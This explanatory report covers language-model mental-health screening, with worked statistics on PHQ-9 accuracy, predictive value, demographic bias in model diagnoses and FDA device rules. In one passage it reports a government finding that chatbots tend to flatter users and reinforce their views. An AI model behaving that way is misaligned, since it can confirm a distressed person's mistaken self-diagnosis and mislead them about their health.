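# Mental-health screening by language models: patient autonomy, misuse, and liability for wrong results

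## What mental-health screening is and how language models do it

Mental-health screening is the testing of people who have no diagnosis to find those who need a proper assessment. Doctors have long done it with short questionnaires. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can now attempt it with ordinary speech and writing, such as a conversation, a diary or an interview transcript. They estimate whether a person has depression, an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), or is at risk of suicide. The result may be a score, a label, a level of risk or a sentence.

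### Screening, diagnosis and triage

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) defines screening as two steps. First, a questionnaire with a cut-off fixed in advance divides people into positive and negative. Then someone assesses the positives further to see whether they meet the criteria for the disorder. A tool that only gives a score leaves out the second step.

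Diagnosis is a qualified clinician's conclusion that a person has a particular disorder, after ruling out other explanations. Triage is sorting people by urgency and by the kind of help they need, usually once they have come forward. People confuse screening, triage and diagnosis because one questionnaire can serve all three purposes. The same high score may prompt an assessment, move a patient up a waiting list or feed into a clinician's diagnosis.

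Health authorities disagree about whether screening everyone for depression is worthwhile. When Negeri and colleagues wrote, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it, while the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care and the UK National Screening Committee did not. A language model that screens well does not settle the dispute, which is also about what happens to people after a positive result.

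### What a PHQ-9 score does and does not mean

The PHQ-9 is the depression questionnaire that general practices use most. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) introduced it in *The PHQ-9* as a measure of severity. Its nine questions about the past two weeks cover loss of interest or pleasure, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling like a failure, concentration, unusual slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The person rates each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose these thresholds partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember. The usual cut-off for a positive screen is 10.

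The nine questions match the nine symptoms of major depression in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), American psychiatry's handbook of diagnoses, but a person can score highly without meeting the DSM criteria. The criteria require at least five symptoms on more than half the days, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. Suicidal thoughts count if they are present at all. Someone who sleeps badly, feels exhausted and has no appetite nearly every day, and who has trouble concentrating on several days, scores 10 without any low mood and doesn't meet the criteria. Even when a patient's answers do meet them, Kroenke and colleagues expect the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making a diagnosis.

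To check the questionnaire, a mental-health professional who did not know their scores interviewed 580 primary care patients by telephone within 48 hours after they filled it in. The table gives the number of patients in each group.

| PHQ-9 score | Major depression | Other depressive disorder | No depressive disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 | 8 | 348 |
| 5–9 | 4 | 23 | 93 |
| 10–14 | 8 | 17 | 23 |
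| 15–19 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| 20–27 | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Of the 103 people who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had none. Only 8 of the 48 people who scored from 10 to 14, a range Kroenke and colleagues call a "gray zone", had major depression. Of the 55 who scored 15 or more, 28 had it, so the paper's claim that such scores usually signify major depression is generous. Five people with major depression scored below 10. A score of 10 is therefore a reason to look further, and how strong a reason depends on how common depression is in the group tested.

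*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a guide for primary care doctors in a series from Massachusetts General Hospital, describes the case of Ms A, a paralegal already in treatment for anxiety. Her PHQ-9 score rises from 5 to 14. She is worn out and lies awake over colleagues who undermine her, yet she still enjoys her usual activities. The score of 14 might reflect depression, her existing anxiety disorder or a bad stretch at work, and only a conversation with someone competent can distinguish among them.

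### Why an interview is the yardstick

No blood test or scan can replace that conversation. Clinicians have always diagnosed mental illness from outward symptoms, KFF Health News reports. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association described how the DSM might one day include biological markers, but said they are not ready for widespread use.

Researchers test a screening tool by comparing it with a structured clinical interview, the usual reference standard (the best available assessment to check a tool against). *What are we really measuring?*, a paper on psychological scales, explains how such an interview differs from a questionnaire with a cut-off. The interviewer asks targeted questions to establish whether the patient meets each predefined criterion, rather than asking the patient to rate how depressed they feel. The symptoms must also have lasted long enough and have impaired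 the person's life.

Interviews differ in how much they leave to the interviewer's judgment. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, describe a semi-structured interview as one in which the interviewer starts from standard questions, may add others, and decides whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word, so a person without clinical training can do it. The type of interview used to define cases affects how accurate a screening tool appears. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 detected a larger share of cases when semi-structured interviews had defined them.

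Many studies skip the structured interview because it is slow and expensive. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a review of tools that analyze speech recordings, counted 15 studies that used a structured interview and 18 that used the PHQ-9 or its eight-question version. A tool that agrees with the PHQ-9 has been shown to reproduce its results, including false positives like the 33 people in Kroenke's clinics who scored 10 or more but had no depressive disorder.

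### A questionnaire in conversation

The most conservative use of a language model is to have it ask someone the questions on an existing questionnaire and score the answers. HopeBot, which a team at University College London built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, does this with the PHQ-9. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes the steps. The user types or speaks, and software turns speech into text. After at most 20 turns of open conversation, the program asks the nine questions in order. At each turn it searches a library of therapy transcripts, a therapist's manual, emotional-support dialogues and helpline directories, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input.

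The model then has to fit each free-form answer into one of the four standard categories, worth 0 to 3 points. If someone answers "maybe sometimes?", HopeBot offers the standard options and asks again. The model adds up the points and uses the usual thresholds to assign a severity label. It applies the scoring rules in its standing instructions afresh in each conversation, without a separate scoring program.

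In a trial with 132 adults in Britain and China, participants filled in the PHQ-9 and then took it again with the chatbot HopeBot. The two totals were close: they were identical for 45% of participants and differed by 1.3 points on average, with no tendency for the chatbot to score higher or lower. But 28% of participants fell into a different severity category, because a point or two is enough to cross a threshold. Everyone took the written version first, so some of the agreement may come from people remembering their answers. Participants were not given clinical interviews, so we cannot tell from the trial whether HopeBot detects depression. Even so, of the 75 people who compared the two results and gave reasons, 53 trusted the chatbot's more.

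### A disorder inferred from ordinary text

Other tools don't ask about symptoms. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, reviewed 18 studies and distinguished chatbots that question a person from models that process words someone has already produced. In one study of the second kind, Shin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two weeks of diary entries from 91 people. Lho and colleagues used 1,064 people's answers to a sentence-completion test, in which the part about how people see themselves was the most informative. Bartal and colleagues looked for signs of PTSD in 1,295 women's accounts of childbirth.

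Researchers use two methods to get a yes or no from such text. They can instruct a model to classify the text, sometimes after showing it a few solved examples or training it further on many. Or they can have a model convert the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures its meaning, and train a second, smaller program to separate people with high questionnaire scores from people with low ones. The method can matter more than the model. When Bartal and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5, it flagged only 20% of the women with probable PTSD. A classifier trained on embeddings of the same kind of stories flagged 85%, but with more false alarms. GPT-3.5 is now old, and a newer model might do much better when asked directly, but a buyer still cannot judge a product by which model it uses.

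Deployers also have to choose a cut-off score. Ohse and colleagues had GPT-4 read transcripts of interviews about social anxiety and estimate each person's score on a separate questionnaire. The questionnaire's usual cut-off is 25, but the model's estimates worked best with a cut-off of 18, so a deployer who kept 25 would have missed people.

What "yes" means also depends on the measure used to define it. The diary study used a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so a flagged diary suggests that its writer would score at least 10, and a clinician would still have to find out why. People writing a diary or a birth story also get no indication from the text that someone may score it.

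### An assessment that nobody set up

The third kind of screening happens without a screening tool. Someone describes a bad month to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and asks what is wrong, and the assistant offers an opinion. The model's input is whatever the person chose to type. No developer has fixed the questions, the two-week period or the cut-off. The assistant gives its yes or no in the text of a reply, and the reader decides how firmly to take it.

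*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* warns that differently worded questions get different answers, and that patients may mistake the answers for professional advice. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes chatbots as tending to flatter users and reinforce their point of view. Someone already convinced that they have bipolar disorder, or that their symptoms are only stress, may well become more convinced.

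An assistant can also fail to raise a possibility that any screening programme would look for. The Massachusetts General guide describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT the case of a new mother with insomnia, mood changes and thoughts of harming her baby. The reply recommended better sleep habits, support, a "safety assessment" and patience, but did not mention postpartum depression or psychosis. Newer models may handle that case better, but they are hard to check because a good answer to one wording does not guarantee a good answer to another.

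### Where the result goes

A screening result can go directly to the person assessed, to a clinician or to a third party, which determines who has a chance to catch a mistake. HopeBot gives users their score on each question, the total, the severity label and some advice, in text and aloud. IGOR, an older chatbot with answer buttons, sends the total to a clinician and does not show it to the user. HopeBot's developers consider this a weakness of IGOR. It does make IGOR less open, but it also lets a clinician ask about a recent death or a thyroid problem that might explain the score before the patient learns the result.

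Third parties include employers, schools, insurers and the police. They usually have no training to interpret a score, and the person screened may not know that a third party has it. They still have reasons to want it. For example, insurers already use DSM diagnoses to decide whether to pay for care, according to KFF Health News.

These routes overlap in practice because patients bring chatbot results to appointments, and a clinician who has never bought a screening tool may still have to respond to them. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of US psychologists surveyed by the American Psychological Association in April 2026 said their patients were using AI, some of them to try to diagnose themselves.

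### How many people ask a chatbot

Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025, according to GAO. *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots for mental health advice* (Brown University School of Public Health, November 2025) had given a lower national figure. Use has probably grown, though differences between the surveys may account for part of the gap.

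British figures show a similar pattern. *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that a quarter of 2,020 students at that university had used generative AI for such support within six months, as had more than a third of those with very low wellbeing. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a British Psychological Society poll in which practitioners reported a 49% rise over twelve months in the number of patients using AI for support. The poll covered 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, so the percentage reflects what they noticed among their own patients and is weak evidence about the wider population. In the same poll, 88% were worried about the lack of clinical oversight.

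Some people use chatbots in place of formal support. When Mind (2026), a British mental-health charity, asked such people why, 31% said they preferred the chatbot and 18% said they could not get formal support. These surveys count people who sought advice or support rather than screening specifically, so how many came away with something like a diagnosis is unknown. Most of these conversations probably take place with general-purpose assistants. In the HopeBot trial, 48 of the 56 participants who had used chatbots before had discussed emotional or mental-health matters with a general-purpose model.

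A clinic, school, employer or app company considering its own tool has several things to settle, in roughly this order. It has to estimate how often the tool will be wrong among the people it will actually test, and find out whether the law treats the tool as a medical device (GAO notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized no chatbot for mental-health care). It then has to decide what people must agree to beforehand, what they will be told afterwards, and how to keep the results from being used for other purposes. It also needs someone ready to act when the tool flags a risk of suicide, and contracts and insurance that reflect who will answer for a wrong result. Only then can clinicians sensibly decide whether a result may influence a patient's care. Someone judging a past decision, such as a regulator or a patient's lawyer, can use the same list.

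## Estimating how often the tool will be wrong

A screening tool misses some people who have the disorder and flags some who don't. Developers usually describe these mistakes with sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Someone with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disorder. It depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the disorder, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. A developer can measure sensitivity and specificity in a trial, but prevalence depends on who takes the test, which only the deployer knows.

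### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a health service screens 10,000 adults, 10% of them depressed, with a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 88%. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* reports about that level for the PHQ-9 at its usual cut-off of 10, so this is a good tool by current standards. Of the 1,000 depressed adults, it flags 880 and misses 120. Of the other 9,000, it clears 7,920 and wrongly flags 1,080. The positive predictive value is therefore 880 ÷ 1,960, or 45%. More than half the flags are wrong, although the tool classifies 88% of all the adults correctly.

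The same steps work for any tool:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of the whole group that the tool flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. Only the prevalence changes in this table, while sensitivity and specificity stay at 88%.

| Prevalence among 10,000 people | Depressed and flagged | Depressed and missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
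|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 60 | 1,140 | 28% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 880 | 120 | 1,080 | 45% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 4,400 | 600 | 600 | 88% | 88% |

A flag from this tool multiplies the odds that a patient is depressed by 88 ÷ 12, or about 7.3, regardless of how common depression is in the clinic. If half the patients are depressed, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 7.3 to 1. If 5% are depressed, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 7.3 to 19, so a flagged patient is still more likely not to be depressed.

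A developer could therefore test a tool in a psychiatric clinic and truthfully report that 88% of its flags were right. If an app company then offers it to the public and 5% of users are depressed, 72% of the flags will be wrong. For 80% of flags to be right in that group at the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 98.8%. In practice, the share of correct flags may fall even further, because people in a clinic tend to have severe and obvious symptoms, and a tool that catches those may miss the milder cases common outside. An employer could also misread the total, because the tool would flag 16% of a workforce in which only 5% are depressed.

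Moving a tool from the general public into a clinic causes the opposite problem, because more of its negative results are wrong. At 50% prevalence, 12% of the people it clears are depressed, so a clinic that turned patients away after a negative result would turn away many who need help. Suicide is far rarer than depression, so a tool that tried to predict it with the same accuracy would produce a higher share of false alarms.

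In Kroenke's PHQ-9 study, the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity for major depression were both 88%, but only 35% of the patients it flagged had major depression, because only 7% of the whole group did. About half of the flagged patients without major depression had a milder depressive disorder. Whether flagging such people counts as a mistake depends on what the deployer plans to offer those it flags.

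### Why an accuracy of 0.86 can mean very little

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, but this figure is easy to misread. One example is *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a Kent State University study that tested five models on interviews with 555 adults: LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. The interviewers asked about stressful experiences, feelings, coping and support, but not about psychiatric symptoms. Separately, clinicians with master's degrees gave the participants the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), the study's reference standard. For each disorder, a model read the transcript, wrote a short explanation and answered yes or no, without solved examples or extra training.

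GPT-4.1 Mini did best on depression, with an accuracy of 0.86. But only 81 of the 555 people (14.6%) had depression, so a program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 0.854. It would be right about the other 474 people and miss everyone with depression. The table compares the best model for each condition with a program that always gives the same answer.

| Condition | Share of participants with it | Best accuracy among the five models | Accuracy of one fixed answer for everyone |
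|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 0.86 | 0.854 ("no") |
| PTSD | 22.5% | 0.81 | 0.775 ("no") |
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 0.72 | 0.730 ("no") |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 0.65 | 0.517 ("yes") |

For anxiety, then, the best model did slightly worse than a program that never read the interviews.

Zhu and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is much harder to inflate in this way. It uses the numbers of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

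MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect tool scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. If a tool gives everyone the same answer, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, which statisticians by convention count as 0. The five models scored between 0.16 and 0.38 across the four conditions. A tool with 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity would score about 0.64 on depression in this group.

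The appendices break the results down by accuracy alone, but an earlier paper from the same laboratory also reports sensitivity and F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value. In *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4.1 Mini on these interviews with a differently worded instruction. For depression, they report an accuracy of 0.865 and a sensitivity of 0.284. Combined with the F1 score, those figures imply that the model found 23 of the 81 depressed people and wrongly flagged 17 others. Its specificity was therefore about 96%, and 58% of its flags were right. Even so, a screening programme that misses seven in ten depressed people is failing at its purpose. For PTSD, the model found 24 of 125 cases, with about three false alarms.

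LLaMA 3 erred in the other direction in the 2025 tests. It caught 76 of the 81 depressed people but also flagged roughly nine in ten of everyone else. A buyer therefore needs both sensitivity and specificity from the same version of a tool at the same setting. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports "up to 89% accuracy and 98% recall" (another word for sensitivity) on PTSD, but no model in the paper achieved both. The 89% accuracy came from a small classifier that found only 29% of the cases, and the 98% recall came from a LLaMA 3 set-up with 25% accuracy.

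Some of the misses probably occurred because nobody had asked these people about their symptoms in the interviews. The study is a fair test of screening from ordinary conversation, but a poor guide to how a chatbot that asks direct questions would perform. Even with clinical interviews, a model can miss most cases of some disorders. In *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (2023), Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 used such interviews to detect depression with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 82%, but it found only 30% of PTSD cases, with a specificity of 98%.

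### Symptoms named, disorder missed

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Mini's written explanations to investigate whether the models had failed to detect symptoms in the Kent State interviews or had detected them and still answered "no." They counted words in three categories: symptoms, trouble functioning, and what they call protective context, such as coping well, keeping up with work or having supportive friends. They then compared the counts for people with a disorder whom the model had flagged with the counts for those it had missed.

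For PTSD, the model's explanations for missed cases averaged 6.3 symptom words, compared with 4.7 for detected cases. For anxiety the difference was smaller, 4.2 compared with 3.5, and the explanations for missed cases also had more words about coping and support, 1.3 compared with 0.7. Missed cases of depression stood out instead because the explanations hardly mentioned trouble functioning. Across all participants, mentions of coping or support were associated with a "no" from the model for every condition. The paper concludes that the model often recognized symptoms and then discounted them when a person seemed to be managing.

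If they are right, the tool will tend to miss people who hold down a job and describe their friends warmly but are still ill. The evidence is limited, though. For PTSD, where the extra symptom words were most striking, explanations for missed and detected cases barely differed in protective language. Counting keywords can also mislead, because an explanation stating that there are no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness still contains three symptom words. A model that is about to answer "no" may well list what it did not find, so some of the "recognized" symptoms may be ones it had ruled out.

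Even a better count would describe only the text. A language model writes an explanation by producing likely words, with no guarantee that they reflect the computation behind the yes or no. Zhu and colleagues make this point themselves. A stronger test would be to delete the passages about coping from a transcript, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A fluent explanation may point a clinician to parts of the conversation worth rereading, but it isn't a record of how the tool decided and doesn't make the result more likely to be right.

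### Errors that fall unevenly

All five models in the Kent State study identified depression more accurately in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women, and LLaMA 3's was 0.89 and 0.72. This gap alone doesn't show bias against women, because accuracy depends on how common depression is in each group (accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)). A tool that is better at clearing healthy people than at detecting depression will be less accurate for whichever sex has more depression, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both.

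Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of the 81 depressed participants were women. Suppose 56 were women and 25 were men, close to the two-to-one ratio that surveys commonly find. Answering "no" every time would then score 0.91 for men and 0.80 for women, almost the same as GPT-4.1 Mini. With the sensitivity and specificity from the 2025 paper, the difference in prevalence alone would produce about 7.5 points of the model's 9-point accuracy gap. On the same assumption, prevalence could create a gap of at most 11 points. LLaMA 3's gap was 17, so that model probably did make more mistakes about women. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on anxiety was 0.69 for White participants and 0.56 for others, which might likewise reflect bias, prevalence or both. A deployer should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately for each group.

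Invented cases avoid the difficulty because a researcher can change the patient's identity and leave everything else the same. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 short case descriptions. Each began with the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age, income level, fluency in English and type of area. The clinical text that followed was identical within each matched pair. Half the cases were textbook anorexia, and half were ambiguous enough to suggest depression or another disorder. Ten models from five families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had to name the most likely diagnosis.

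The models answered anorexia for almost every textbook case, regardless of the patient's identity. Their answers to the ambiguous cases varied widely with identity. They diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients, and anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 7% of Latine patients. None of 720 answers about White women was depression. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

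The abstract's claim that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis is based on an odds ratio. The rates themselves differ by a factor of 2.5, which is still serious. The study shows that the models answered the same clinical facts differently, but not which patients they got wrong, because the ambiguous cases deliberately had no single right answer. The models also had no chance to ask questions. Some of the shifts match clinicians' known habit of overlooking anorexia in Black and Latine patients. Others reverse the stereotype, since the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women. A deployer therefore can't correct for the models' bias by assuming that it matches the familiar human bias.

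The way a patient writes can also affect a model's accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on general medical cases, including whether the patient should stay at home, see someone in person, or have a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the language more colorful or more hesitant, while keeping the medical content. Ten physicians and five models judged the cases. On the original wording, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. With colorful wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

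Because the rewording may have accidentally changed the medical facts, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewording often made this worse. In a screening programme, that would mean more false alarms.

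A developer can't simply train a mental-health screening tool to ignore tone, because an anxious tone that would be irrelevant in a case about a rash may be evidence in a conversation about anxiety. But how dramatically people write also depends on their age, culture and first language. A deployer can check whether this affects the results by running the same answers through the tool in several styles.

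### What the published figures add up to

The Kent State results are worse than most published results. Morales Gil and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and reported that language models detect depression and anxiety with a sensitivity of 84% to 93% and a specificity of 80% to 96%. At 10% prevalence, the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the condition) is 32% at the lower ends of those ranges and 72% at the upper ends. Even these more favorable results therefore don't establish that most flags would be correct.

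The upper ends of the sensitivity and specificity ranges also seem to come from two different tools, so a buyer who expects both from one product is expecting a result that no tested tool achieved. In the table of studies, the highest figures match Shin's study of 91 people's diaries, where GPT-3.5 without extra training had 93% sensitivity and a version with extra training had 96% specificity. The version without extra training had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.844, so its specificity was only about 76%.

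Most of these studies checked the models against questionnaires, so a tool's errors come on top of the questionnaire's. The samples ranged from 20 people to about 3,900, and the reviewers found a moderate risk of bias in important respects. Their search ended in May 2025, so the models they covered are old.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of 201 studies from 2019 to 2024, suggests that the field has mostly studied people unlike a typical deployer's patients. Nearly three-quarters of the studies concerned depression, 76% used English text, and most relied on social-media posts and on models derived from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Only 38% had an author with a medical affiliation. A good score on social-media posts is weak evidence of accuracy in a clinic conversation, because the writers, the words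 and the definition of a case all differ.

### The same interview, 880 set-ups

A study's accuracy figure describes one combination of model, instruction, answer format and scoring rule. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) measured how much those choices matter by having 880 such combinations, built from 11 openly available models, rate the same 189 interviews. Lin compared the ratings with participants' scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on self-harm, and 30% of participants had scored 10 or more.

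Lin compared the set-ups by AUC, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a positive questionnaire than to one with a negative questionnaire. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect tool, and researchers often treat 0.70 as acceptable. Two randomly chosen set-ups that both passed 0.70 disagreed about whether to flag a person 40% of the time. No participant received the same result from all 880 set-ups.

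Some set-ups rate everyone too high and others too low, which AUC doesn't show because it measures only ranking. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost identical AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of them with positive questionnaires, Qwen would flag 24 people, 16 of them correctly, and miss 14. Mistral would flag 80, 29 of them correctly, and miss one. Reversing the answer key, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", shifted the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

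Developers often report that a tool's answers are consistent with one another, and Morales Gil and colleagues list high consistency among the strengths of older rule-based chatbots. But in Lin's data, consistency across the eight questions had no relation to how well a set-up ranked people. A model can form one wrong impression of someone and apply it to all eight symptoms.

Lin used 40 participants with known PHQ-8 scores to reset each set-up's cut-off so that it flagged about the right number of people. Average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between set-ups halved to 20%. Answering "no" for everyone would have been right 70% of the time. Resetting the cut-offs did more to correct the number of people flagged than to correct who was flagged, so two recalibrated tools would still give a clinic partly different lists of patients.

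Lin tested models of modest size, with at most 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and did not let them reason before answering. Larger models in the study ranked people better, but their cut-offs were no more reliable. It is unknown whether the most capable commercial models also have unreliable cut-offs.

### Stronger models in late 2026

Newer models are clearly better at diagnosis in tests, though most of the improvement has been shown on simulated patients. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 345 simulated patients covering 23 psychiatric disorders. Each was a program with a hidden clinical profile that disclosed a fact only when the model asked about it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the right diagnosis in 70% to 77% of cases, while two older open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, did so in 41% to 51%. The stronger models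 still collected only about 70% of the evidence that their own diagnoses required. More importantly for screening, every simulated patient had a disorder, so the test could not measure specificity, the share of healthy people a model correctly clears.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on real people as well as simulated patients. It compared a version given a plain instruction with a fuller system that had a notepad, written interviewing skills and access to the diagnostic manual ICD-11. On 81 simulated patients, the fuller system ranked the exact diagnosis first in 60.5% of cases, compared with 51.9% for the plain version. Then 101 adult volunteers talked to one version or the other in Persian. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided whether each supported any diagnosis, which is close to a screening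 decision. The fuller system matched their judgment 79.6% of the time and the plain version 65.4%.

Those two groups had only 49 and 52 people, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The psychologists also judged the model's conversations without interviewing anyone themselves. If the model never asked about trauma, they could not tell that it had missed PTSD.

Google DeepMind instead trained a model by having it practice with simulated patients. To test it, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, had 32 psychiatrists play patients and 15 others grade the transcripts. The graders judged the list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of conversations, up from 33% before the training. The trained model still missed at least one critical question in 61% of a separate set of simulated intakes. Google reasonably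 used psychiatrists to avoid exposing real patients to an unproven system, but psychiatrists know which facts matter, and real patients may not.

So the newest models are much better at diagnosis than those in most published screening studies, and a deployer should not apply the Kent State figures to them. But the 10,000-person calculation needs sensitivity and specificity measured against a clinical interview in a group where most people are well, and none of these three tests provides them.

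### Checking the tool on the people it will test

A deployer can fill part of that gap with its own trial. Forty local patients with completed questionnaires are enough to reveal a badly placed cut-off, as Lin showed, but far too few to measure sensitivity. If 12 of the 40 are depressed and the tool finds 10 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. Narrowing the margin to about six points either way takes roughly 100 people with the disorder, which at 10% prevalence means interviewing about 1,000 people. Few clinics could do this, so it is reasonable to expect it of the developer.

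Interviewing only the people the tool flags costs less and measures the positive predictive value directly, but it can't identify anyone the tool has missed. To find missed cases, the deployer also needs to interview a random sample of the people the tool doesn't flag. If the tool will serve groups that differ in language, sex or ethnicity, the deployer needs a sample from each group.

The error estimates apply only to the version tested. When Lin ran the same model, Qwen2.5 7B, in a compressed form with different software, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. The estimates therefore need to be redone after any update, even one the developer considers purely technical.

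## Checking whether the tool is a regulated medical device

A company usually has to show a regulator or an independent body evidence that a regulated diagnostic tool works, but it can sell an unregulated app without ever measuring the app's sensitivity or specificity. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, whether a tool counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, so the same language model can be a medical device in one product and an ordinary app in another.

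### What the maker intends

US law defines a device to include anything intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, apart from some kinds of software that Congress has excluded. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for a panel of outside experts, explains that the agency judges intention by the maker's words, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. An app may therefore count as a device even if its terms of use say "this is not a diagnosis", for example if it is advertised as detecting depression, or if it asks the nine PHQ-9 questions and displays a severity label.

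Calling the tool a screen doesn't exempt it from device regulation either. FDA considers a device diagnostic if it is intended to contribute to a patient's assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis. One type of diagnostic device already on the market measures inattention and impulsiveness during a task but doesn't determine whether the person has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

A maker can still avoid FDA review in three ways. The product may qualify as a general wellness product, or it may be exempt as software that advises professionals. FDA may also consider it a device but choose not to enforce the rules because the risk is low, which it calls enforcement discretion. FDA does this for an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises.

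### The wellness policy

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, covers low-risk products that make only wellness claims. Claims about relaxation, stress, sleep or self-esteem qualify. Claims that a product will help treat an anxiety disorder or that a computer game will diagnose autism do not. A maker may mention some chronic conditions if it claims only that healthy habits may reduce the risk of them or help people live well with them. One of FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety".

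To decide whether a product is low-risk, FDA asks whether it is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether its technology could endanger people unless specific controls are applied, as with lasers and radiation. These questions suit exercise equipment better than chatbots, because a chatbot's main danger is a bad reply to someone in distress. FDA also notes that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

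### The exemption for software that advises professionals

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on January 29, interprets an exemption that Congress created in 2016. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
- It works with medical information about a patient, such as symptoms and test results, or with general medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
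- It gives recommendations to a health professional and leaves the judgment to that person.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

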